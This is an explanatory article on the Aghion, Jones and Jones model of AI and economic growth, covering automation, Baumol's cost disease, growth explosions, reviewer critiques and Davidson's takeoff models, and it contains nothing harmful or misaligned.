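# Aghion, Jones and Jones on AI and Economic Growth: Automation, Baumol Bottlenecks and Singularities

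## How the model joins automation of goods production to Baumol's cost disease

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines what happens to growth, and to the division of income between workers and owners of capital, as machines take over more of the work that people do. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, circulated it as a working paper in October 2017. In a 2023 reply to reviewers, published with The Unjournal's signed public evaluations of the paper, the three economists recalled that it grew out of the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI. The University of Chicago Press published the final version in 2019 as a chapter of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*.

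Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. A model of AI must therefore also fit the history of earlier machines, which rules out many models. In theirs, output comes from combining many tasks. Labor performs each task until it is automated, and then capital (machines, buildings, software) performs it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, and the labor share is the rest.

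The model's other ingredient is Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly become more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

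### Zeira's model and the historical record

The starting point is a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Zeira multiplied the quantities of all the tasks together, each raised to a fixed power, with the powers adding up to 1. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1, in which each task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. One unit of labor produces one unit of a task, and after automation one unit of capital does the same. If firms assign labor and capital to tasks in the best way, the model collapses (up to a constant) to

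Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital, L labor, and α the combined weight of the automated tasks. The exponent α is also the capital share.

If technology improves at a rate g, it directly raises output per person at that rate. An economy that invests a constant fraction of its output also builds more capital, which raises output further and so funds more investment. Long-run growth is therefore g/(1 − α), where α is the capital share. With g at 1% a year and a capital share of one third, growth is 1.5%. Automating enough tasks to raise the share to one half increases growth to 2%.

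So two centuries of automation should have pushed both the capital share and the growth rate steadily upward. Neither moved much for most of the twentieth century, and in 1961 Nicholas Kaldor listed their stability among the basic facts of growth. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the labor share of US national income stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall only in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

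Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had proposed one solution in 2016. Researchers might invent new tasks for people as fast as they automate old ones, which would keep α constant. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead kept the list of tasks fixed and changed σ.

### The task production function

Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and write X_i for the quantity of task i. Output is then

Y = A (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

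and the integral simply adds up over all tasks. With σ below 1, ρ is negative. A task that the economy performs in tiny amounts therefore makes X^ρ very large and drags total output down, while a task it performs in enormous amounts has an X^ρ close to zero and can help no further. The paper's name for this is a "weak link" production function.

Let β be the automated share, the fraction of tasks done by capital. Spread the capital evenly and each automated task gets K/β units of it; each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labor. The sum inside the brackets becomes β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ, and collecting terms gives

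Y = A [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If markets are competitive, so that each input earns what its last unit adds to output, income divides as follows:

capital share / labor share = [β/(1−β)]^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

The two terms on the right push the capital share in opposite directions. Automating more tasks raises β and with it the capital share, much as in Zeira's model. Accumulating more capital per worker raises K/L, which lowers the capital share because ρ is negative. Automated goods become so cheap that total spending on them falls, even though people buy more of them. This is Baumol's cost disease, caused by automation. Aghion and colleagues describe the outcome as a race between the two forces. They set the path of β from outside the model instead of modeling the research that produces automation, because they judged that economists know too little about that research to choose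 the assumptions that would decide the race.

In this example, σ = 1/2, so ρ = −1, and output is measured as a multiple of what the same workforce would produce without any automation.

| Capital per worker | Output, half of tasks automated | Capital share | Output, 90% of tasks automated | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 9% | 11 | 89% |
| 100 | 3.96 | 1% | 55 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 3.996 | 0.1% | 93 | 7% |
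| Unlimited | 4 | 0% | 100 | 0% |

Down each column the economy accumulates capital and the capital share collapses. From left to right it automates, and the share jumps back up.

Output also has a ceiling. As K grows without limit, its term in the production function vanishes, and output approaches [1/(1−β)]^(1/(1−σ)) times that of the all-labor economy. At σ = 1/2, the ceiling is 4 times all-labor output with half the tasks automated and 100 times with 90% automated. The fourfold gain consists of two doublings. One comes from workers concentrating on half as many tasks, which gives each of those tasks twice the labor, and the other from the automated tasks becoming so abundant that they no longer limit output. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With half the tasks automated, it is barely above 2 times all-labor output when σ is close to zero and about 1,000 times when σ is 0.9.

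The production function can be rewritten as Y = A F(BK, CL), where B = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) scales capital and C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ) scales labor. When σ is below 1, automation lowers B and raises C, a result the paper describes as surprising. Most people would expect automation to make capital more effective. In the example, moving from 50% to 90% automation cuts B from 4 to about 1.2 and raises C from 4 to 100. Automation lets capital perform more tasks, but it also spreads a given stock of capital more thinly across them, and the second effect is larger. Labor is concentrated on fewer tasks, so economists call this kind of automation labor-augmenting and capital-depleting. When σ is above 1, automation raises B and lowers C.

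Automating one more task raises output only if capital is plentiful enough that each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor (K/β greater than L/(1−β)). Otherwise firms do better to leave the task with people.

### Balanced growth with almost everything automated

Balanced growth means growth at a constant rate with constant capital and labor shares, and growth theory has long tied it to labor-augmenting technical change. Because automation in the model is partly labor-augmenting, Aghion, Jones and Jones next look for a path of β that produces balanced growth.

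If a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do is automated every year, and technology doesn't otherwise improve, the human fraction 1−β shrinks at the rate θ and C grows at θ/(1−σ). At σ = 1/2, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year yields long-run growth of 2% a year with a constant population. An economy that starts with no tasks automated would automate about 63% of them in the first century and 90% after some 230 years, but never all of them.

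The capital share also approaches a constant. The ratio of capital to output tends to s/(g+δ), where s is the fraction of output invested, g the growth rate and δ the depreciation rate. At that ratio, investment is just enough to replace worn-out capital and keep the capital stock growing as fast as output. The capital share tends to this ratio raised to the power ρ. With 20% investment, 5% depreciation and 2% growth, capital is about 2.9 times annual output, and the capital share tends to 35%. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, it rises from zero and levels off at around a third. Labor then earns about two thirds of income for a fraction of tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and capital cannot do them. Each automated sector, such as farming, keeps shrinking as a share of GDP, so the automated part of the economy maintains its share only because new tasks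 keep being automated.

Aghion, Jones and Jones give an exception in a footnote, for which they thank Restrepo. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, the effective labor supply CL outgrows the capital stock, capital becomes the scarce input, and its share goes to 100%. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 7.5% of the remaining tasks automated each year. C then grows by 15% a year, which is also the fastest that capital can grow with a 20% investment rate, 5% depreciation and one unit of output per unit of capital. Automating faster than this leaves long-run growth at 15%, because capital accumulation limits it.

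A more awkward limitation is that balanced growth generally requires that nothing except automation improve. Real machines keep improving after they take over a task, as when farming moved from the plow to the tractor, the combine harvester and then GPS guidance. When A rises too, the capital share, the growth rate or both tend to rise. Growth could still be balanced if better machines lowered the capital share exactly as fast as automation raised it. That looks like a coincidence, but the paper points to a 2017 model by Gene Grossman and colleagues in which something similar is optimal.

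In the first of two further simulations, A grows by 2% a year and automation proceeds at the pace that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. Output growth still speeds up, because under constant shares it equals the growth of A plus β times the growth of capital, so capital accumulation contributes more as β rises. In the second, A grows by 0.4% a year and automation alternates between 30 years on and 30 years off. Around year 100, that economy has a high capital share and slow growth, rather like the United States in the 2010s. The resemblance is weak evidence, since other values of the same parameters produce quite different paths, as the paper acknowledges.

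### Evidence from capital shares

If automation has been speeding up, the capital share may show it. Aghion and colleagues looked first at US industries. The aggregate capital share has risen since at least 2000, and they found the rise in agriculture, construction, chemicals, computer manufacturing, motor vehicles, publishing, telecommunications, and wholesale and retail trade. The main exceptions were education, health and government, where the share had been flat or slightly rising since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that they do not explain.

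They then turned to transport equipment because carmakers buy the most industrial robots. They bought more than 56% of new robots in 2014, compared with under 12% for the next industry, computers and electronics. The capital share in transport equipment rose strongly in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but fell in Italy and Britain after 1995. By 2014 it ranged from over 50% in the United States to around 20% in Britain. Differences in automation alone can't explain such a wide gap.

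The most direct test compared the number of robots each industry added between 2004 and 2014, relative to its output, with the change in its capital share. The two had little correlation. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, using European and American data for 1993–2007, likewise found no systematic link between robots and factor shares, though robots were associated with higher labor productivity. These results are compatible with the model, in which automation and cost disease push the capital share in opposite directions. One would also expect them if robots were still too few to matter, or if the growth of dominant firms, higher markups and weaker unions were moving capital shares at the same time. The paper raises all of these possibilities.

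Philip Trammell, one of the two economists who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, read the robot evidence as support for the model. He also thought Aghion, Jones and Jones had undersold their best result. The capital share and the ratio of capital to output have both risen over the long run. In an ordinary production function with a fixed β, those two trends together imply that σ is above 1, a conclusion Thomas Piketty accepted despite considerable evidence against it. The task model can produce both trends with σ below 1, because β rises. Trammell therefore counted the rising capital share as a strength of the model. He called the stop-start simulation, which removes that rise to match the textbook facts more closely, an "awkward model-tweak".

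The other reviewer, Seth Benzell, objected to the assumption that the economy invests a constant fraction of its output. In Benzell's own work with co-authors, the young save out of their wages for retirement. Automation moves income from them to older owners of capital, who spend it, so saving falls, sometimes by enough to leave later generations poorer. The model of Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones rules out that outcome by fixing the investment rate. The rate chosen matters even on the balanced path. If investment in the worked example falls from 20% of output to 10%, growth still tends to 2%, but the limiting capital share rises from 35% to 70% and the threshold for runaway automation drops from 7.5% of remaining tasks a year to 2.5%. In their reply, the three authors agreed with both reviewers' points.

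Benzell's second objection concerns the data. In national statistics, the income left after workers are paid includes both the ordinary return on machines and buildings and pure profit, which a firm earns from market power or a scarce asset. Several of the studies the paper cites as rival explanations for a rising capital share argue that the profit share rose instead. Benzell suspects that σ is below 1 and that the share of physical capital has been falling, while the returns to scarce inputs that complement automation appear as profits. Trammell and Benzell agree about σ but disagree about which kind of income has grown. If Benzell is right, the rising capital share that Trammell cites in the model's favor is partly a result of counting profit as capital income.

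Newer figures make the question more pressing but don't answer it. The labor share of the US nonfarm business sector was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series, which also includes farms, the labor share fell further in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%. On a broader measure, employee pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter, while the share going to corporate profits was the highest on record, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Record profits fit Benzell's account, although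 measured corporate profits also include the normal return on shareholders' capital.

AI explains little of this. The decline began two decades before the current systems existed, and economists still disagree over how much of it comes from weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Growth has also stayed on trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.1% a year, above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. In Zeira's model, a fall in the labor share of this size should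 have brought visibly faster growth. The task model allows a high capital share with ordinary growth, but a rise in markups could also produce that combination.

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) present preliminary estimates that the share of US income going to software capital rose sharply from 2017, mostly in the industries that produce software and only modestly elsewhere. Across nine industries in 12 countries, they estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.54, close to the σ of the worked example. The two numbers measure the same thing only if each task is done entirely by labor or entirely by capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones assume this, but Bontadini and colleagues consider it a very strong assumption.

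Aghion, Jones and Jones also found a distortion in how capital income is recorded. A firm that rents AI through the cloud is in effect using capital, but statisticians record the fee as an ordinary purchase, so the capital income is counted at the cloud provider instead of at the firm that uses the service. Across the whole economy the two errors roughly cancel, unless the providers also earn monopoly profits, in which case the measured capital share is too high.

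## How automating research could produce a singularity, and what could prevent it

In the goods model, Aghion and colleagues assume the rate at which technology improves. They then apply the same reasoning to research, which produces better technology. Machines already do some research tasks, such as sequencing genomes, analyzing data and solving mathematical problems. If they come to do most of the work, technology could improve faster, the extra output could pay for more machines, and those machines could do more research. Whether growth then settles at a steady rate or keeps accelerating depends on how much of the research machines do, how essential the rest is, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

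### The idea production function

The idea production function gives the rate at which research inputs and existing knowledge produce new technology. Aghion and colleagues build research out of tasks, just as they did goods:

Ȧ = A^φ [(BK)^ρ + (CS)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Ȧ is the new technology produced each year and S is the number of researchers. B and C scale capital and labor as before, but β is now the share of research tasks that are automated. In this model, people make all the goods, so output is A times L. This assumption isolates the effect of research.

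The parameter φ describes how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new knowledge. At φ = 1, a constant research effort raises technology by the same percentage every year. At lower values, ideas get harder to find. If φ is −2, the economy needs eight times the research effort each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, capital keeps accumulating and researchers become the scarce input. With σ and φ both below 1, technology reaches a higher level, but its long-run growth returns to the old rate, which depends on growth in the number of researchers. For example, raising the automated share from 50% to 90% at σ = 1/2 makes C 25 times larger, and with φ = −2, technology ends up about 2.9 times higher. A one-time rise in automation would increase growth permanently if φ or σ were 1. If σ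 were above 1, capital could replace researchers entirely, and growth would explode under fairly general conditions without any further automation, which is one reason the paper treats σ below 1 as the natural case.

Continuous automation has a lasting effect. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and technology grows at

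g_A = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ)

where g_C is the gain from this concentration and g_S the growth in the number of researchers. An earlier model that Charles Jones published in 1995 had only g_S, which made long-run growth depend on population growth. With automation, growth can continue even if the number of researchers is constant.

Automating 1% of the remaining research tasks a year makes g_C 2% at σ = 1/2. With researchers and population growing at 1% a year and φ = −2, the formula gives growth of 1% a year, compared with a third of 1% without automation. But the formula holds only if capital per researcher grows faster than g_C, a condition Aghion and colleagues state in a footnote. That condition fails here because capital per researcher grows only as fast as technology. Machines therefore become the scarce input in research, and growth settles at 0.5% a year. In this economy, automating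 faster stops helping once g_C reaches 0.5%, because output doesn't grow fast enough to pay for the extra machines.

### Growth explosions

Writers such as I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil have predicted a technological singularity, but they don't all mean the same thing by it, so the paper distinguishes two cases. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting Type II and Kurzweil, who gives a date of around 2045, as predicting Type I. Benzell, in his review for The Unjournal, called this the best taxonomy of economic singularities he had seen.

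Full automation of goods production leads to a Type I singularity. Output becomes AK, the level of technology times the capital stock, and workers no longer limit it. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, describe such capital as able to "self-replicate". Output then grows at g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output invested and δ is the depreciation rate. With 2% technology growth, 20% investment and 5% depreciation, output grows by 17% a year when A is 1 and by 37% when A has doubled, 35 years later. Trammell pointed out that technology need not grow exponentially. With a constant population and ordinary human research, A grows by a shrinking percentage each year but still rises without limit, so the growth rate of output also rises without limit.

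Full automation of research can do more, even if people still make all the goods. The idea production function becomes Ȧ = K A^φ. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, and the capital produces more technology. To show what follows, Aghion and colleagues first let technology stand in for capital, giving Ȧ = A^(1+φ). If φ is above 0, the solution is

A_t = [1 / (A_0^(−φ) − φt)]^(1/φ)

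The denominator reaches zero, and technology becomes infinite, at t* = 1/(φA_0^φ), where A_0^φ is the initial growth rate. If technology starts out growing at 2% a year and φ is 1/2, the singularity occurs after 100 years. For much of that time the economy looks fairly normal. After 50 years, technology is 4 times its initial level and growing at 4% a year. After 90 years, it is 100 times its initial level and growing at 20% a year, and after 99 years, it is 10,000 times its initial level and growing at 200% a year.

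Restoring capital to the equation changes when the explosion happens, but not whether it happens. The product of the growth rates of technology and capital is proportional to A^φ. Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so its growth rate must exceed a constant times A^(φ/2), which is enough for a Type II explosion. If φ is below 0 and the population is constant, growth instead slows as technology advances.

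Futurists usually describe a different path, in which an AI first improves itself and then transforms the economy. Aghion and colleagues model this by separating cognitive from physical tasks. The AI's productivity at cognitive tasks follows the same equation as before, with a parameter ω in place of φ, so intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date if ω is above 0. But if physical tasks are essential, infinite intelligence does little to raise output directly. It produces an output singularity only if the AI can also keep improving the technology of physical work. In their example, Aghion and colleagues assume that the rate of this improvement rises with the AI's intelligence. A firm ceiling on physical productivity would prevent the output singularity even if intelligence became infinite.

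### An explosion with some tasks still done by people

When σ is below 1, even a few essential human tasks prevent a singularity. The Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1, is different. Let α be the automated share of goods tasks, b the automated share of research tasks, and η the exponent on technology in goods production. With a constant number of workers and researchers, capital and technology follow

K̇ = s A^η K^α L^(1−α) − δK

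Ȧ = K^b S^λ A^φ

where λ is the exponent on researchers. A Type II explosion occurs if

γ = [η/(1−α)] · [b/(1−φ)] > 1

The first bracket is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock, and the second is the percentage by which a 1% increase in capital eventually raises technology. If their product is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last. If it is exactly 1, the economy grows exponentially at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, growth fades.

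With η = 1, φ = −2 and equal automated shares in goods and research, the threshold for a singularity is 75% automation. At 80%, 1% better technology leads to 5% more capital, which leads to another 1.33% improvement in technology. At 70%, the same 1% leads to only 0.78% better technology. If φ is 0 instead, the threshold falls to 50%.

These thresholds are harder to reach than they sound, because α is also the capital share in the Cobb-Douglas case. With a capital share of one third and φ = −2, γ is only 0.5 even if machines do all the research. The capital share would have to exceed two thirds for γ to exceed 1. Bontadini and colleagues' estimate of the elasticity is also well below the 1 that the Cobb-Douglas case requires.

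Trammell found an error in the published proof of the condition. The proof multiplies the two growth rates together, as in the research example, and ends with the claim that technology's growth rate exceeds A^((γ−1)/2). The last step adds the exponents incorrectly: before the square root, they sum to η + α + b + φ − 3, not γ − 1. If η is 1 and the other three are 1/2, the correct sum is −1/2 even though γ is 2, so the inequality does not prove that an explosion occurs.

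Trammell supplied a valid proof. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, posted a shorter one by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He had long used the problem to test AI models, and wrote that he wished he had found this proof himself in 2017. The condition γ > 1 is unchanged. The new proof replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving depreciation aside, k then increases at a rate proportional to a^(η/(1−φ)), and a at a rate proportional to k^(b/(1−α)). The product of these two exponents is γ. Combining the equations shows that the rate at which a increases is eventually at least a constant times a power of a, with an exponent above 1 exactly when γ is above 1. When γ > 1, technology therefore becomes infinite at a finite date. Depreciation doesn't prevent this, because the feedback eventually outgrows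 it.

Trammell also drew a stronger result from the example: full automation of both goods and research always gives a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. As α approaches 1, the first bracket in γ grows without limit, so no fixed value of φ can keep the product below 1. Capital that reproduces itself grows exponentially even with stagnant technology, and exponential growth in research inputs is enough to keep technology advancing, which speeds up the growth of capital. The value of σ no longer matters either, because no human tasks are left. Trammell wrote that this result "could have been the paper's headline result", but the paper never quite states it.

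Trammell also objected that the paper takes the pace of research automation as given, though this automation presumably results from research itself. The paper therefore doesn't show when the process can sustain itself. He noted that if research does drive its own automation, growth becomes explosive for some parameter values. Charles Jones and Tonetti later built a model in which automation arises from within the economy, and found that growth accelerates remarkably slowly.

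### Tasks that resist automation and ideas that run out

Aghion and colleagues raise four objections to these scenarios. One is that AI may never be able to do every essential task. Growth could still be faster than today, but explosions that dispense with labor would be impossible. Even if AI could do every task, firms might not use it for all of them, and growth depends on the machines they actually use. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* observes that expensive buildings still hire doormen, though automatic doors are common. The essay also claims in its title that partial automation could be enough for explosive growth. In the task model, this holds at σ = 1. Below 1, partial automation can bring a burst of fast growth, but not a singularity.

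Another limit is the difficulty of finding new ideas. Many economists think innovation is becoming harder, which implies a low φ, but the reason matters. Benjamin Jones has argued that researchers must learn ever more before they can contribute anything new. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might avoid this problem. But if innovation is harder because people discovered the easiest ideas first, AI could not remove the shortage. Aghion and colleagues argue that AI may then improve the fishermen but doesn't change "what is in the pond". The same shortage could slow an AI's improvement of itself.

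This rules out a singularity if machines automate only research and φ is negative. If they also automate goods production, Trammell's result means that a constant φ, however low, doesn't rule one out. To prevent it, ideas would have to run out or become harder to find at an increasing rate. Even if technology stopped improving, a fully automated economy could keep growing exponentially by accumulating capital, as long as investment exceeded depreciation.

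The evidence for a low φ is also open to dispute. Studies show that individual products need ever more research to keep improving, but *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that when one product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs can switch to a new one with more room for progress. Aghion and colleagues similarly conjecture that if AI handles imitation, human researchers could concentrate on new product lines, and ideas might become easier to find. On the other side, Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Will parallelization limits delay an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that millions of automated researchers may still be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results, a constraint that Aghion and colleagues' examples omit.

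### Essential tasks and the laws of physics

Some tasks may remain hard to improve even after machines take them over. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, and the leading supercomputer of 2016. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. When σ is below 1, the tasks that improve slowly determine output.

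Aghion and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that makes productivity infinite in some tasks but cannot improve the rest. Output then depends entirely on the tasks it cannot improve. The formula for the output ceiling in the goods model applies here too, if labor moves to the tasks that still need it. At σ = 1/2, infinite productivity in 99% of tasks raises output 10,000-fold. The remaining tasks therefore prevent a Type II explosion but allow an enormous one-time gain. If machines can also perform those tasks cheaply, and productivity in them improves even a little, growth can still accelerate.

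The paper cites Moore's Law as a cautionary tale because economic growth didn't accelerate during the long exponential improvement in computer chips. Charles Jones repeats the warning in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), noting that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. He still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. Faster chips left most tasks to people, so the history of chips is better evidence about partial automation than full automation.

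Trammell thinks models with a singularity are useful even though a singularity is physically impossible. Economists already use models of exponential growth, which cannot continue forever either. A model with a singularity helps economists identify the conditions under which growth should accelerate, and roughly how dramatically. On this view, physical limits count against an acceleration only if they bind early.

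### Creative destruction

The remaining objection concerns incentives. In the paper's appendix, an innovator earns monopoly profits until a better product replaces the old one. Each innovation takes two steps. First a broad new technology appears, at an average rate μ, which AI could increase. People must then invent a product that uses it, which they do at a rate λn, where n is the number of researchers and λ now measures their productivity. The next broad technology can arrive only once that product is in use. Average growth is

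g = ln(q) · μλn/(μ + λn)

where q is the factor by which each innovation raises productivity. If both steps take ten years on average, an innovation arrives every 20 years. Making the first step instant would cut this to ten years and double growth, as long as people did the same amount of research.

Aghion and colleagues argue that if machines discovered the next technology immediately, a new product would become obsolete as soon as it reached the market. Nobody would have a reason to develop it, so human research would stop and growth would fall to zero.

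However, Aghion and colleagues' printed equations don't lead to this result. In them, a firm keeps earning profits after the machine discovery, until a person invents the product that replaces its own. As μ becomes infinite, the reward for research falls only to its level in an ordinary model with one-step innovation, where people still do research and the economy still grows. Growth would fall to zero only if the machine discovery itself ended the firm's profits. The equations do support the weaker claim that faster machine discoveries discourage some human research and so offset part of their own benefit.

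The appendix also gives two exceptions. If AI can perform the second step as well, human incentives no longer matter and growth can explode again. And if speeding up machine discovery costs money, nobody will pay for it once human research has stopped, so growth never reaches the point where it stops. A footnote adds that AI might make such discoveries almost free, which would bring back the problem of growth stopping. Trammell observed that copying or displacing other firms' innovations could face its own bottlenecks, a possibility the paper leaves to readers to work out.

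### Imitation, organization and pay

Aghion and colleagues also speculate about how firms might respond to AI. If AI makes reverse engineering easier, market leaders might innovate to stay ahead, but too much imitation would remove the reward for innovating, and firms might rely on trade secrets instead of patents. AI could also make companies flatter by helping managers monitor staff, correct mistakes and delegate decisions, while more of the work goes to self-employed contractors. British data show that working at a research-intensive firm raises pay more for low-skilled workers than for high-skilled ones. By analogy, Aghion and colleagues suggest that firms that use a lot of AI may outsource more low-skilled jobs but pay a larger premium to the low-skilled workers they keep. The data measure spending on research, not use of AI, so the analogy is untested. Benzell found this part of the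 paper disappointing because it has no model to organize the conjectures, and thought AI just as likely to increase centralization and the dominance of superstar firms. Trammell considered it too informal and open-ended, and didn't see why it focused on firms when other theories of growth give institutions or human skills a central role.

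## How Davidson and others built takeoff models on the paper

The 2017 paper states conditions for an explosion but gives no dates or probabilities. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), wanted both. To set its priorities, Open Philanthropy needed a rough idea of when AI might transform the economy.

### Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth

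Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year, could occur by 2100. At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years. This is a much weaker condition than a singularity, since output only has to grow very fast for a while.

One argument for explosive growth is that growth has sped up before. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop in which ideas raised output, output supported more people, and people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth in the leading economies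 has been roughly constant since. AI that replaces workers could restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems even if higher output no longer leads to more people.

Davidson's second argument starts from models that economists built to explain steady modern growth. If capital can substitute very effectively for labor, most of these models also predict explosive growth, as do Aghion and colleagues' cases of full automation. Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones commented on Davidson's report.

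One of the main objections, based on Baumol's cost disease, is that a few tasks AI can't do would hold back everything else. In the task model, these tasks put a ceiling on output but still allow a long burst of growth. At σ = 1/2, automating 90% of tasks allows output to rise 100-fold, enough for more than 17 years of 30% annual growth. Automating half of them allows a fourfold rise, enough for about five years. An economy that has already used up part of the gain has less room to grow. So bottlenecks prevent explosive growth, as Davidson defines it, only if automation stops early or proceeds slowly.

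Expert opinion was against Davidson. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, experts expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and all of them gave a 90% chance that growth would be below 5%. Davidson gave some reasons to discount this: the experts didn't specialize in such forecasts, nobody had shown them the longer history of growth or suggested AI as a mechanism, and the survey didn't ask about extreme outcomes.

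Davidson concluded that explosive growth was "plausible but far from certain". *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a literature review, reports that he put the chance of human-level AI arriving in time for such growth by 2100 at over 30%. It also reports a figure of over a third, which appears to be the chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth. If so, the overall probability is at least 10%. Davidson also considered stagnation plausible, because ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth falls.

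### The 2023 takeoff model

Aghion and colleagues took the path of β, the automated share, as given. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tied this share to the computing power used to train AI. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

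The model's central quantity is effective compute, the number of calculations in the largest training run adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms, and automating 20% of them 10^32. Takeoff therefore means crossing a 10,000-fold gap. The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about 100-fold, and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 100,000-fold. He considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

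Larger budgets, better chips and better software close the gap. Davidson fitted idea production functions for chips and software to past data. Each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If twice the research effort produces new ideas twice as fast, these figures correspond to φ of 0.8 for chips and 0.2 for software. Both are far above the −2 in the earlier examples, so diminishing returns are much weaker.

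As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. This speeds up research and raises output, and both add further to effective compute. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* names the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones as an example of the earlier work it draws on. Davidson thought, though, that his treatment of automation was perhaps closest to a model from 2000 by Robin Hanson.

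Each of the three areas of work has its own production function, in which tasks are complements. According to the summary Open Philanthropy published, if AI automates a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because people concentrate on the remaining tasks. The upper limit, which applies if AI supply is unlimited, is the same as the output ceiling in Aghion and colleagues' goods model. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, or σ = 2/3, which makes that limit [1/(1 − x)]^3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

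Davidson also added a bottleneck that remains after AI can do all cognitive work. Some tasks can be done only by machines and equipment, not by people or AI. He guessed that with unlimited AI but no new equipment, hardware research could speed up about 100-fold while total output rose only about sixfold. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the rise in output at about fourfold. In software research, computing power for experiments plays the role of equipment. He measured takeoff mainly by what AI can do because these limits could make GDP lag far behind.

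The contribution of each assumption is easy to follow in the results. A simple calculation without any automation gives a takeoff of about 8 years. Modeling investment in more detail lengthens it to 12 years, and letting AI automate research and production shortens it to 5. Davidson then drew the parameters at random many times to reflect his uncertainty, and the median fell to 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. (The separate model description, apparently based on another set of runs, gives a median of 3.6 years.)

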